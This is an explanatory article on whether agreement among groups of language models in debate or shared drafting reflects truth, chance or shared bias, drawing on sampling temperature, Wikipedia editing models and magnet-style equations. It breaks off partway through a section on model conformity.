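# Do Language Models That Debate or Draft Together Agree on the Truth, or by Chance?

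## What would make a group's agreement truthful, and what would make it arbitrary?

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Developers can run several copies of a model as a group. The copies either answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, or take turns editing one text until enough of them accept it. Researchers have tried such groups on legal, medical and financial decisions, hoping that models that check one another will make fewer mistakes than one model alone.

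These groups often end up agreeing, and the causes can be very different. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, asks whether the agreement reflects collective reasoning, systematic bias or mere chance. Here, an agent is one participant in the group, usually one running copy of a model. A run is one discussion, from the first answers to the last. Consensus means that all or nearly all agents give the same answer or accept the same text.

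### Why one model gives different answers

A language model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and τ is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the next token determines the answer, and "yes" scores 2 while "no" scores 1. The model picks "yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 62% at temperature 2, and about 97% at temperature 0.3. At temperature 0 it always picks the top-scoring token.

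Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before the draw. In nucleus sampling, which *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) sets out formally, the draw covers only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, "no" can be drawn at temperature 1 but not at 0.3, where "yes" alone exceeds the threshold. Longer replies still vary at 0.3 because most steps leave more than one candidate. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a different word early on can lead to a different argument and answer.

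Even at temperature 0, a model may not give identical replies to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can slightly change the model's token scores.

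Temperature can only spread out the answers a model already has. If "yes" led by 10 points in the example above, the model would still pick it 99% of the time at temperature 2. In the word-association tests of *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), the largest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, barely varied its responses even at temperature 2. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports a similar result for judgments about the meaning of sentences, with 20 samples per item at temperatures from 0 to 2, and concludes that sampling one model many times is not the same as sampling many people. Ten copies of a model are closer to one person asked ten times than to a committee of ten. They share a leaning, which is the answer the model tends to give before it receives any input from other agents.

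### A debate and a drafting session

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, for a set number of rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) used a typical version, with five agents running the same small model at temperature 1. Each agent first answers the question alone. In the next round, each receives a new prompt containing the other agents' latest responses, its own latest response and the question, with an instruction to use the opinions "carefully as additional advice" and revise its answer. All five revise at once, so no agent sees another's new answer until the following round. After two, three or five such rounds, a program selects the most common final answer. Selecting the most common of the first, independent answers instead would be a majority vote without discussion, which is the natural baseline for measuring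 what debate adds.

In joint drafting, the agents work on one shared draft instead of writing separate answers. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for experiments on groups of models, provides a procedure of this type. For example, three agents might have to write a recommendation on whether a town should build a tram line. Agent 1 reads in its prompt that nobody has proposed a solution yet, and writes a paragraph in favour. Agent 2 receives the task, the current draft and the discussion so far. It can reply with "[AGREE]", or with "[DISAGREE]", an explanation and an improved version. It disagrees and adds a sentence on cost, and its version becomes the current draft. Agent 3 reads that version and agrees, as does agent 1 on its next turn. The session stops once enough agents agree, and the experimenter can set the threshold at more than half of them, more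 than 66% or all of them.

Such sessions can be short. When Becker and colleagues required only a majority to agree on questions that take several steps of reasoning, most discussions ended within three turns. Discussions averaged 1.75 turns when every agent could see all the messages and 2.61 when each saw only the last one. Edits can also be light. In the writing teams of *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), the median similarity between consecutive drafts was 0.89 out of 1, and none of 34 revisions amounted to a rewrite.

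In turn-by-turn drafting, only the first agent writes without seeing an earlier draft. Other procedures avoid this. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, also describes "collective refinement", where every agent first writes its own answer and then improves it after seeing all the others. This makes drafting similar to debate. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (2025), agents propose separate paragraphs and vote each one up or down, and a fixed rule assembles the document from the votes.

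### Three ways to agree

A group's agreement is truthful when the agents choose an answer because it is correct, so that they would choose a different one if the facts were different. It is arbitrary when early random differences decide the answer, so that the group agrees on different answers from run to run. It is bias-driven when the group agrees on the same answer in nearly every run because its members share a leaning, whether or not that answer is correct.

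Imagine ten agents who debate whether a number is prime until they agree. They debate 97, which is prime, in 100 separate runs, and then 91, which looks prime but equals 7 times 13, in another 100. With invented but plausible counts, the three kinds of consensus would look like this:

| Kind of consensus | Is 97 prime? (correct: yes) | Is 91 prime? (correct: no) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 96 runs yes, 4 no | 5 runs yes, 95 no |
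| Arbitrary | 53 runs yes, 47 no | 48 runs yes, 52 no |
| Bias-driven | 97 runs yes, 3 no | 96 runs yes, 4 no |

The bias-driven group gets 97 right because its agents say "prime" to any odd number without an obvious divisor, and only the second question reveals this bias.

In the arbitrary group, the agents agree in every run, but chance determines which side they choose. They must be influencing each other a great deal, because ten agents who each tossed a coin and ignored one another would all match in only 2 runs out of 1,024. Real counts will often fall between the rows. A fair lottery repeated 100 times gives each side between 40 and 60 wins about 96% of the time, so a split of 75 to 25 would suggest that the group leans toward one side but that luck still plays a large part.

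### The ball on the hill

Physicists call what happens in the arbitrary case spontaneous symmetry breaking. The rules favour no outcome, but small fluctuations push each run towards one. For example, a ball may rest on the exact top of a smooth hill with the same slope and valley on either side. The slightest movement of air pushes it to one side, and it rolls down into that valley. Over 100 tries, it ends in the left valley about half the time.

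In a group of agents, the random draw of tokens can tip the group toward one answer, and conformity, meaning how strongly an agent moves toward what the others say, can then enlarge that lead. Suppose six of ten agents happen to open with "yes". If two of the other four read the count and switch, the next round starts at eight to two. Török, Iñiguez and colleagues (2012), in *Opinions, Conflicts and Consensus*, found symmetry breaking in a mathematical model of people who edit a common product, with Wikipedia in mind.

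If the ground tilts very slightly to the right, the ball rolls right every time in still air, and someone who saw only where it landed might think the tilt was steep. In gusty weather it still lands on the left now and then. How often it lands on each side therefore depends on the tilt relative to the gusts. Likewise, a group's slight bias can look like a firm conviction when there is little noise. Tanaka observed both conditions in groups of GPT-4o agents that had to agree on "Dog" or "Cat" as a name. The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but with 800, where random differences largely average out, a weak asymmetry made "Cat" win consistently.

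Truthful consensus also needs a tilt, but one that depends on the question, toward "yes" for 97 and toward "no" for 91. In bias-driven consensus, the tilt is toward "yes" whatever the number. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) builds this distinction into a model of debate by writing each agent's leaning as the sum of a preference for the correct answer and a systematic shift that comes from training. An actual language model presumably has both, and on a given question they may favor the same answer or different ones.

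### Repeating the run and swapping the labels

Suppose the ten agents debate 97 once and all end at "yes". According to the table, a truthful group would do this in 96 runs out of 100, a biased group in 97 and an arbitrary one in 53, so a single run is weak evidence of which kind of group it is. The transcript is of limited help, because agents in a debate write out reasons regardless of what settled their answer.

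To check whether a group's agreement is due to chance, researchers can run the same discussion from the start several times and count how many runs end on each side. If two sides were equally likely, ten runs would all end on the same side only about once in 500 attempts, so a modest number of repeats can rule out pure chance. Becker and colleagues complain that several studies of debate do not account for this variation between runs.

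Repeat runs have to test the whole group, not just its members one by one. Testing members alone is still useful, and *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) checks in the first round for a strong preference, before interaction has had any effect. But *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to experiments in which agents that tested as unbiased in isolation still produced a collective bias once they interacted. The repeats also need fresh randomness. At temperature 0 a second run is nearly a copy of the first, so an agreement reached by chance would recur as reliably as one reached for a reason.

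The other check is to swap the labels by listing the options in a different order, and see whether the group's choice follows the content or stays with the letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from a single model, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, which was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. With "heat" at A, the model chose A, which was correct. When "heat" was moved to B, C and then D, the model still chose A, which now read "electrical", "solar" and "light". In two of those three orderings the preference for A was slight, with 56% of the probability on A and 44% on "heat". The choice in those two would have been close to a coin toss at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it was A every time.

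The effect of the correct answer's position depends on the model and on how it answers. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer at A throughout a benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions, then at B, C and D. When the prompt included worked examples and the model answered without reasoning first, the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell by 56.9 percentage points as the correct answer moved from A to B. When the examples included step-by-step reasoning, its largest gap between positions shrank to 5.5 points. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.2 points without reasoning, and models trained to reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. But on a Chinese version of the test, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points even when it was prompted to think step by step.

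If a model changes its answer after one swap in order, that does not prove it favors a particular place in the order. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, found that shuffling the options changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of leading models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers. About as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, which suggests chance. Because average accuracy stayed about the same even when a quarter of the small models' answers changed, the comparison must be made question by question, with several runs in each order. For a shared draft, the equivalent test is to reverse the order in which the brief presents the two views.

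Swapping labels detects only a preference for a label or a place in the list. When Okawa's groups of agents assembled share portfolios, they concentrated on American companies, and agents with that kind of preference would pick the same shares wherever they were listed. Detecting it requires questions for which the preferred answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as with 91 and 97, and someone who knows the correct answers. For a forecast or a policy recommendation, there may be nobody who does. Repeats and swaps can then show that an agreement isn't due to chance or a habit of picking A, but they can't show that it is true.

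## How can editing a common product push everyone to one side?

The model by Török and colleagues shows, step by step, how people who edit the same article can turn small early differences into a position that everyone accepts. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014) later developed the model more fully. Each simulated person in the model is a number that changes according to fixed rules.

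### Talking and editing

Each agent holds an opinion x between 0 and 1, and the common product has a position A on the same scale. Iñiguez and colleagues give the example of the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both South Korea and Japan claim. An agent at 0 would fully support one country's claim, an agent at 1 would fully support the other's, and an article at 0.5 would favor neither.

Agents influence one another by talking and by editing. Talking follows a rule called bounded confidence, in which people listen only to those who already think much as they do. Two groups of researchers introduced it independently in 2000, according to a survey by Lorenz (2007), *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*. The program picks two agents at random and compares their opinions. If they differ by less than a tolerance ε_T, both agents move to the midpoint; otherwise, neither moves. With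 ε_T = 0.2, agents at 0.50 and 0.62 both move to 0.56, but agents at 0.50 and 0.75 ignore each other.

Talking alone does not unite the agents. If their opinions start out spread evenly at random, the agents settle into roughly 1/(2ε_T) groups whose opinions are too far apart for them to talk to each other. With ε_T = 0.2, there is usually one large group near the middle and a small one toward each end. The modelers call the agents in the small groups extremists, meaning only that their opinions are far from the main group's.

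For editing, the program picks one agent at random and compares its opinion with the product:

- If |x − A| > ε_A, the agent edits the product: A → A + μ_A(x − A)
- If |x − A| ≤ ε_A, the agent moves toward the product: x → x + μ_A(A − x)

Here ε_A is the agent's tolerance for the product, and μ_A is the share of the gap that one step closes. A low ε_A represents a touchy subject. Rudas and Török (2018), in *Modeling the Wikipedia to Understand the Dynamics of Long Disputes*, suggest reading a low μ_A as a long article, because a single edit barely changes the tone of a long text. In a group of language models, ε_A would correspond to how readily an agent accepts a draft, and μ_A to how much of it the agent rewrites.

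Suppose the product is at 0.50, agents tolerate a gap of up to ε_A = 0.075, and each edit closes a fraction μ_A = 0.45 of the gap. An agent at 0.90 is 0.40 away, so it edits the product, moving it by 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 to 0.68. An agent at 0.70 is then only 0.02 away, so it leaves the product alone and moves to 0.691 itself. A third agent is at 0.50, where the product started. It is now 0.18 away, so it edits the product back to 0.599.

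In the simulations, the agents first talk until they have formed groups. After that, each time step in a group of N agents has N conversations and N encounters with the product. The run ends at consensus, defined as every agent tolerating the product. The agents may still differ a little, since with a tolerance of 0.075, two agents up to 0.15 apart can both accept the same text.

### Why a fixed group always agrees in the end

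The separate groups never merge unless they edit a common product. When everyone edits one, a finite population whose members stay the same always reaches consensus, as long as ε_A and μ_A are both strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof relies on each step moving either an agent partway toward the product or the product partway toward an agent, so the overall range of positions can shrink but never widen. Suppose the agent with the highest opinion is at 0.9, the product is at 0.50, and the program happens to pick this agent for editing several times in a row. Its edits move the product to 0.68, then 0.779, then 0.833. The gap is now below 0.075, so on the fourth pick the agent moves instead, down to about 0.870. Whenever the agent moves after a run of edits like this, it moves by at least μ_A × ε_A × (1 − μ_A), which is about 0.019 here.

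An agent can always bring the product within reach in a limited number of consecutive edits. After n edits in a row, the gap between agent and product is (1 − μ_A)^n times its original size, so at these settings five edits are enough even if the two start at opposite ends of the scale. The chance that a particular agent is picked four times in a row is only 1 in 10,000 in a group of 10 and 1 in 100 million in a group of 100. But the chance is never zero, so given unlimited time, such streaks will keep happening until every agent is within the product's reach.

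The product thus connects agents who would never talk to each other. Iñiguez and colleagues compare it to an extra agent who is willing to deal with everyone, and note that in earlier models a few open-minded agents could connect groups in the same way. The proof does not cover how long agreement takes or where on the scale it happens, both of which depend on ε_A and μ_A.

### Three outcomes, of which one is lopsided

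Simulations by Török and colleagues showed three kinds of behavior:

| Regime | Example settings | What happens | Final position of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable center | ε_A = 0.075, μ_A = 0.2 | Extremists at both ends keep editing and the main group barely moves | Near 0.5, usually with the dispute still going on |
| Swings | ε_A = 0.075, μ_A = 0.45 | The main group moves back and forth between the extremists and absorbs them | Toward one end |
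| Conversion | ε_A = 0.15, μ_A = 0.7 | Extremists from both ends join the main group | Near 0.5 |

In the stable-center regime, each edit is too small to satisfy an extremist, and agents near the middle soon undo it, so the text stays moderate while the dispute continues. The time to reach consensus grows exponentially with the number of agents. When Iñiguez and colleagues stopped their simulations after 10,000 time steps, most runs in this regime had not reached it.

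In the conversion regime, a single edit by an extremist can bring the product within that extremist's tolerance. Suppose the main group is at 0.5 and the product has drifted to the edge of that group's tolerance, which is 0.65 when ε_A = 0.15. An extremist at 1 then edits the product to 0.895, which is close enough for the extremist to accept, so it starts to move inward the next time it meets the product there. With the settings of the swings regime, the edge is at 0.575 and the same extremist moves the product only to 0.766, still far outside its tolerance. The boundary between the two cases is μ_A = 1 − ε_A/(1/2 − ε_A).

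In this model, editing a common product pushes everyone to one side only in the swings regime, where agents have little tolerance and each edit moves the product a moderate distance. The rules treat 0 and 1 alike in all three regimes, but in the other two the product stays near the middle.

### Why the center gives way

Whether the main group stays in the middle depends on which way it drifts after a small push. Török and colleagues calculate its speed as

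v = V · n · ∫ ρ(A) (A − x) dA, taken over positions A within ε_A of x

where x is now the main group's opinion, n is its share of all agents, ρ(A) is the probability of finding the product at position A, and V is a positive number that depends on μ_A. The integral covers only positions within ε_A because agents move toward the product only when they tolerate it. The group therefore drifts to whichever side the product is on more, on average, while it is within that range.

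At exactly 0.5, with equal numbers of extremists at each end, the two sides balance. Suppose the main group then shifts to 0.52. If edits are small, the product stays near the middle of the scale, mostly below the group's position, and the group moves back, so the balance is stable. If edits are larger, the product is more often above the group's position while it is within range, so the group moves further from the middle and the balance is unstable.

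The reversal probably happens because editors move the product further when they are further from it. As the main group drifts to the right, edits by extremists on the left increasingly move the product out of the group's range, where it can't influence the group. Extremists on the right make smaller edits, which are more likely to leave the product within range. Iñiguez and colleagues found that the center becomes unstable when μ_A is about three times ε_A, give or take 0.1. For ε_A = 0.075, this happens at a μ_A of around 0.225, where an extremist at 0.9 moves the product from 0.50 to 0.59, just beyond the main group's tolerance. The exact threshold depends heavily on where the extremists start.

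Once the main group has left the middle, the relative size of the two extremist groups determines which way it moves next. Suppose it drifts to the right and takes the product with it. The extremists on the right find the product acceptable and begin to join the main group, while those on the left keep editing. Török and colleagues calculate that the drift reverses when one extremist group outnumbers the other by more than 25%. If each end started with 20 agents, the main group would turn around once fewer than 16 were left on the right, then move left and absorb agents there.

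After a few swings, no imbalance is left to reverse the group, and everyone settles near the end the group visited last. Large groups agree about as quickly as small ones because the reversals depend on proportions, not on head counts. The rules favor neither end, so where the group settles depends on the random opinions at the start and the order in which the program picks agents.

To measure this, Iñiguez and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times at each setting, recorded the product's final position in each run, and calculated the standard deviation of those positions. They used it as what physicists call an order parameter, a number that is zero while a symmetry holds and becomes larger once the symmetry breaks. If half the runs ended at 0.2 and half at 0.8, the average would be 0.5, the same as if every run had ended in the middle, but the standard deviation would be 0.3 instead of 0.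 The standard deviation measures how much the runs differ from one another, not how much the agents disagree within a run.

In the stable-center regime, the final positions formed a single peak near 0.5. In the swings regime, they formed two peaks, one toward each end. Adding agents made the peaks sharper in both cases, so in the swings regime the side a group ends up on is no less random when the group is larger. In Tanaka's naming groups, a slight preference showed more clearly as the groups grew, but the agents in this model have no such preference.

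### The effect of having more extremists

The original model gives every agent the same tolerance. Rudas and Török made agents less tolerant the further their opinions were from the middle. An agent with opinion x has a tolerance of c − m|x − 0.5| for both talking and editing. With c = 0.25 and m = 0.33, an agent in the middle tolerates a difference of 0.25, and an agent at either end tolerates only 0.085. Rudas and Török simulated 100 agents in three groups, with equal numbers at the two ends, and repeated each setting 500 times.

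When only a few agents started at the extremes, the final positions formed two peaks far from the middle. As the share of extremists rose, the peaks moved closer together, and at around 60% to 70% they merged into one central peak. Rudas and Török explain that when there are only a few stubborn extremists, one side eventually wins, but when there are many, they take an active part in the discussion and moderate one another. With few extremists, the product was still close to the middle after 100 time steps in most runs, but much further from it after 10,000.

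Rudas and Török call a product biased whenever it is away from 0.5, but the consensus in these balanced groups was arbitrary, not bias-driven.

A large moderate group can also prolong a dispute. Rudas, Surányi and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and coping with extremism in an online collaborative environment*, found that with one moderate group and two extremist groups, agreement came faster the more extremists there were. They then tried two moderate groups, with opinions at 0.25 and 0.75, and extremists at 0 and 1. When extremists made up less than about 35% of the agents, the moderates merged first and left a small, unhappy group at each end, which prolonged the dispute. Above that share, each extremist group merged with the moderates next to it, and the two remaining camps then converged quickly.

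### Newcomers and edit wars

Real groups of editors change over time, so Török and colleagues gave each agent a small probability at every step of being replaced by a newcomer with a random opinion. Agreement is then permanent only if the tolerance ε_A is above 1/(2 − μ_A), which is about 0.53 when μ_A = 0.1. At lower tolerances, a newcomer who can't accept the product will eventually arrive.

One such newcomer does little damage, because a few edits move the product far enough to satisfy them. Dissatisfied agents at both ends cause more trouble, since an edit that satisfies one end upsets the other. If new extremists arrive faster than these two-sided disputes settle, the conflict becomes permanent. In simulations by Iñiguez and colleagues with a tolerance of 0.42, a replacement probability of 0.001 gave long peaceful periods with short disputes, 0.002 gave occasional long conflicts, and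 0.003 gave nearly continuous conflict. Török and colleagues found that the conflict depends on the number of newcomers per time step, not on the size of the group.

They compared these results with Wikipedia, where editors who disagree sometimes repeatedly undo each other's changes. *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues, 2012) had identified three long-term patterns in these edit wars, and *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024) gives an example of each. The article on the bombing of Dresden went through one period of conflict and then settled down. The article on Japan has alternated between peace and conflict, and the one on anarchism has never been at peace.

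The comparison needs one measure of conflict for real articles and another for simulated ones. For real articles, the researchers look for pairs of editors who have each undone the other's work at least once. They weight each pair by the number of edits made by its less active member, add up the weights and multiply the total by the number of editors involved. This gives little weight to vandals, who rarely have many edits. For the model, Iñiguez and colleagues add up the size of every change to the product, weighted by how long the agent who made it has been in the group.

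The simulated conflict curves had the same three shapes as the real ones. Iñiguez and colleagues also chose one article for each shape: one on the Muhammad cartoons in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, one on Iran and one on Barack Obama. After they tuned the model's settings, its quiet periods had a similar distribution of lengths to those in the three articles.

These results support the model's account of when editors fight, but they offer little evidence about who wins, because the conflict measure counts how often editors undo each other and not which way the article moves. Iñiguez and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the editors' opinions and that the value of A is not their main concern. The settings they matched to Wikipedia also use tolerances between 0.30 and 0.42, which would fall in the conversion regime in a group without newcomers. The match could therefore hold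 even if the lopsided outcomes of the swings regime never occurred on Wikipedia.

A different model can also produce similar conflict curves. In *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia* by Gandica, Sampaio dos Aidos and Carvalho (2014), agents never talk to each other directly. They edit the article, sometimes restore an old version and gradually lose interest. With tolerances of 0.18, 0.10 and 0.05, the model produced low, medium and high conflict that resembled the histories of the articles "Hiccup", "Timur" and "Jesus". A good match with conflict patterns therefore can't show which rules real editors follow.

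### Do real articles end up on one side?

Rudas and colleagues also tested the regimes against Wikipedia's records of banned users. In their simulations, an agent who edited the product was banned from its next turn to edit with a probability equal to the square of its distance from the product. In the conversion regime, the distribution of the number of bans per agent closely resembled those of the English, German and Persian Wikipedias. The main exception was users with a single ban, many of whom may be vandals banned permanently at the first offense. The other regimes fitted less well. Rudas and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia editors mostly reach agreement as in the conversion regime, where extremists move toward the middle.

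They found a further sign of this in 13 language editions. Editions with more discussion-page activity relative to article edits also had a higher share of edits that undid earlier ones. This is consistent with the conversion regime, in which more talking slows agreement. This evidence is weaker because disputes over an article could themselves cause people to talk more.

Neither test measures an article's position, but Greenstein and Zhu did so for articles on American politics in *Is Wikipedia Biased?*. They took 1,000 phrases that Democrats and Republicans in Congress used at different rates in 2005 and checked which party's phrases each article favored. In January 2011, about 40% of the 70,668 articles contained enough of these phrases to give a result. When they compared the first and last versions of each article, they found that most had kept their original leaning. Only 11 articles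 went from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican wording, and 16 went the other way.

This is only weak evidence against the swings regime, in which the product crosses the scale several times, because comparing only the first and last versions would miss swings in between. An article would also look stable if its first few editors had settled its direction by chance. Shared leanings may also play a part, since the articles in 2002 leaned clearly toward Democratic wording on average. By 2010 the average was close to neutral, mostly because new articles leaned the other way and not because editors had corrected the old ones. Repeat runs could distinguish chance from a shared leaning, but Wikipedia's editors have written each English article only once.

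### A model without a correct answer

Yasseri, who worked on the original model, warns that an article all its editors agree on may not reflect the range of their opinions, "let alone the objective truth". In the simulations, the final product can be far from the average of the agents' initial opinions. Its distance from the truth can't be measured, because no position on the model's opinion scale is correct.

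The correct position is not necessarily 0.5, so distance from 0.5 does not measure error. If the correct position were 0.2, the swings regime would end up near it in some runs, while the conversion regime would converge on the wrong answer almost every time. If it were 0.5, the conversion regime would look very accurate, even though its agents had done nothing to find the facts.

The agents in the model respond only to one another's opinions and to the product. Because the modelers left the facts out, the agents would reach the same agreement whatever the facts were. Real editors can look up a source, and a good source may change their minds. Testing whether that is enough to prevent an arbitrary outcome would require a model with a correct position and agents who receive some information about it.

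## How does a slight leaning become a unanimous answer?

The agents in the editing model don't favor either end of the scale, but language models usually lean toward one answer, even when the answers are equally good. Okawa describes a debate among agents with such a leaning using equations that physicists developed for magnets. Each atom in a magnet points up or down and tends to line up with the others. An outside magnetic field can favor one direction, and heat disturbs both effects. In a debate, an agent's answer corresponds to the atom's direction, its leaning to the field, and the randomness of its choice to the heat.

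### One agent's choice and the group's average

Suppose there are two possible answers, scored +1 and −1. The group's average answer, m, is 1 if everyone chooses +1, −1 if everyone chooses −1, and 0 if the group is evenly split. If 60% choose +1 and 40% choose −1, m is 0.2.

Three numbers determine how an agent responds to this average: its conformity J, its leaning h, which is positive if it favors +1, and the noise T. An agent that sees the average m gives +1 a score of Jm + h, and gives −1 the opposite score. It then chooses by the same formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities:

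p(+1) = exp[(Jm + h)/T] / (exp[(Jm + h)/T] + exp[−(Jm + h)/T])

The agent's expected answer is p(+1) − p(−1), which simplifies to tanh[(Jm + h)/T]. The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, has an S-shaped curve that rises steeply through 0 and flattens out near −1 and 1. In a large group, the average answer is close to the expected answer, so the average in the next round is

m(t+1) = tanh[(J m(t) + h)/T]

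In words, the group's next average depends on how strongly its agents follow the current average and which way they lean, relative to the noise. Because h combines the preference for the correct answer with the bias from training, under this equation the group can become unanimous on a false answer as easily as on a true one.

### Why small leads grow when J/T is above 1

For small inputs, tanh(x) is almost equal to x. Near an even split, the equation therefore reduces to

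m(t+1) ≈ (J/T) m(t) + h/T

Each round multiplies the lead by J/T and adds a small push of h/T. If J/T is below 1, the lead shrinks between pushes, and m settles near h/(T − J). If J/T is above 1, the lead grows every round until almost all the agents are on one side and the curve flattens.

In an invented example with J = 1 and h = 0.02, the agents start evenly split. At T = 0.5, an agent on its own would choose +1 only 52% of the time.

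| Round | m at T = 0.5 | Split at T = 0.5 | m at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 52 to 48 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 56 to 44 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 64 to 36 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 76 to 24 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 90 to 10 | 0.019 |
| Final | 0.96 | 98 to 2 | 0.020 |

At T = 2, the same agents never get beyond a split of 51 to 49.

With a leaning, the group's split changes gradually around J/T = 1. At T = 1.1, just short of the threshold, the group in this example settles at about 59 to 41. Crossing the threshold does not guarantee unanimity. With no leaning and J/T = 1.2, the group levels off at about 83 to 17. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) calculate that a group quickly reaches full agreement only if J/T is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

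### How much is left to chance

The table's figures are for an infinitely large group. In a group of N agents, the first answers are random draws, so the first-round average varies around 0.04 with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. With 100 agents, the standard deviation is about 0.1, more than twice the 0.04 that comes from the leaning.

A group that starts slightly on the −1 side can still move to +1, because the leaning pushes it that way. At T = 0.5, conformity and the leaning cancel at an average of about m = −0.04, where conformity doubles the average to −0.08 and the leaning adds 0.04 back. A group moves toward +1 if its average is above this tipping point and toward −1 if it is below.

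The favored answer therefore wins unless the first-round average falls more than 0.08 below its expected value. The probability of winning is about Φ(0.08√N), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The formula gives 79% for 100 agents, 99% for 1,000 and 60% for 9. But nine agents cannot split evenly, so +1 needs at least five of the first nine answers, which happens 55% of the time. Each later round is also a random draw, which lowers the figure for 100 agents to about 75%.

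So the same agents reach a nearly arbitrary consensus in a group of nine but a bias-driven one in a group of 1,000. Debates usually involve three to ten agents, according to Okawa, so chance can easily outweigh a leaning this slight. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.2, each agent alone would choose +1 in 69% of cases, and even a group of nine would settle on +1 in about 99% of runs.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that in naming games, too, outcomes match deterministic predictions once the group is large enough. Without any leaning, the tipping point is exactly 0 and only chance can decide which side the group takes. Tanaka calls this case memetic drift.

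### Portfolios, judges and two meaningless symbols

Okawa first looked for the effect in two practical tasks. In the first, ten agents running GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed how to invest $10,000, read the other proposals and revised their own. Okawa ran 50 seven-round debates at each temperature and measured bias as the share of the money in American assets. In the second task, six agents judged 148 pairs of answers, choosing the better answer from each pair, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. The judges were either all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, and bias meant favoring answers from their own model.

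The groups settled on a biased answer within one or two rounds at a temperature of 0.1. Their initial biases had less effect at 0.8 and 1.4. Groups run below 0.5 also earned lower investment returns and agreed less with human judges.

Okawa tested the equation on eleven models from five families, using two tasks with no correct answer. In the first, agents chose between the symbols O and I. In the second, they chose Jane or John for jobs such as coordinating a security detail or arranging food and drinks. After the first round, each agent saw a list of the others' answers, without reasons, and the instruction "Update your answer". Okawa could adjust the leaning by adding a fixed amount to the score of one answer's token.

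A small adjustment brought the group close to unanimity at low temperatures, but it took a large one at high temperatures. In the Jane and John task, groups of agents running Llama 405B, the largest Meta model tested, were nearly unanimous within a few rounds. For groups of 11 agents at a temperature of 1.2, the fitted equation also predicted fairly well how the final average changed with the leaning.

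Okawa then varied other features of the debate. Agreement weakened when each agent saw fewer of the others and when nucleus sampling left more tokens to choose from, as the equation predicts. The effect of showing agents one another's confidence is unclear. It lowers conformity according to a figure caption but raises it according to the main text, and the appendix doesn't settle the matter because it omits the prompt. The text also lists prompts that make agents more eager to please as weakening agreement, although the equation predicts the opposite.

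### A measure that ignores which side won

In the symbol and name tasks, an arbitrary consensus would be just as lopsided as a biased one, though Okawa reasons that any lopsided agreement there reflects bias, since neither answer is correct. Most of the results for these tasks give only the absolute value of m, which measures how strongly a group agrees but not which answer it agrees on. The average would be 1 whether 20 runs all ended at O or ten ended at O and ten at I. Near-unanimity with a weak leaning and a low temperature could therefore come from a small bias that grew or from chance.

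The close match between the equation and the experiments doesn't show which of these explanations is right either. For many of the predictions, Okawa started the equation from each run's actual first-round average. If chance had put that average on one side, the equation would still have correctly predicted that the group would stay there.

The portfolio and judging tasks give better evidence that bias drives consensus, because their measures show which way a group leans. If a group had bought mostly American stocks in half its runs and mostly foreign stocks in the other half, its average proportion of American stocks would not have been high.

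A low temperature can produce agreement even when the agents don't influence each other. In that case J = 0, and the equation becomes m = tanh(h/T). A leaning of 0.2 then gives an average of 0.20 at T = 1, but 0.96 at T = 0.1, because each agent almost always picks its own favorite. The first round of a debate shows how much the agents agree before they interact, and Okawa found that bias increased after that round.

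Some of the later movement may still come from agents reconsidering their own answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five GPT-4o agents on exam questions on which the agents had initially disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the other answers, the agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to another agent's answer when the agents could see what the others had chosen. The share that changed without outside influence ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Researchers need a comparison group of agents that reconsider alone before they can count the shifts in a debate as conformity.

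### Do the models follow the majority?

Okawa estimated each model's conformity and leaning by fitting the equation to how the average changed from one round to the next. DeepSeek V3 had the highest conformity. Llama models and the base version of Qwen also had positive conformity and little gender leaning. The GPT models had negative conformity.

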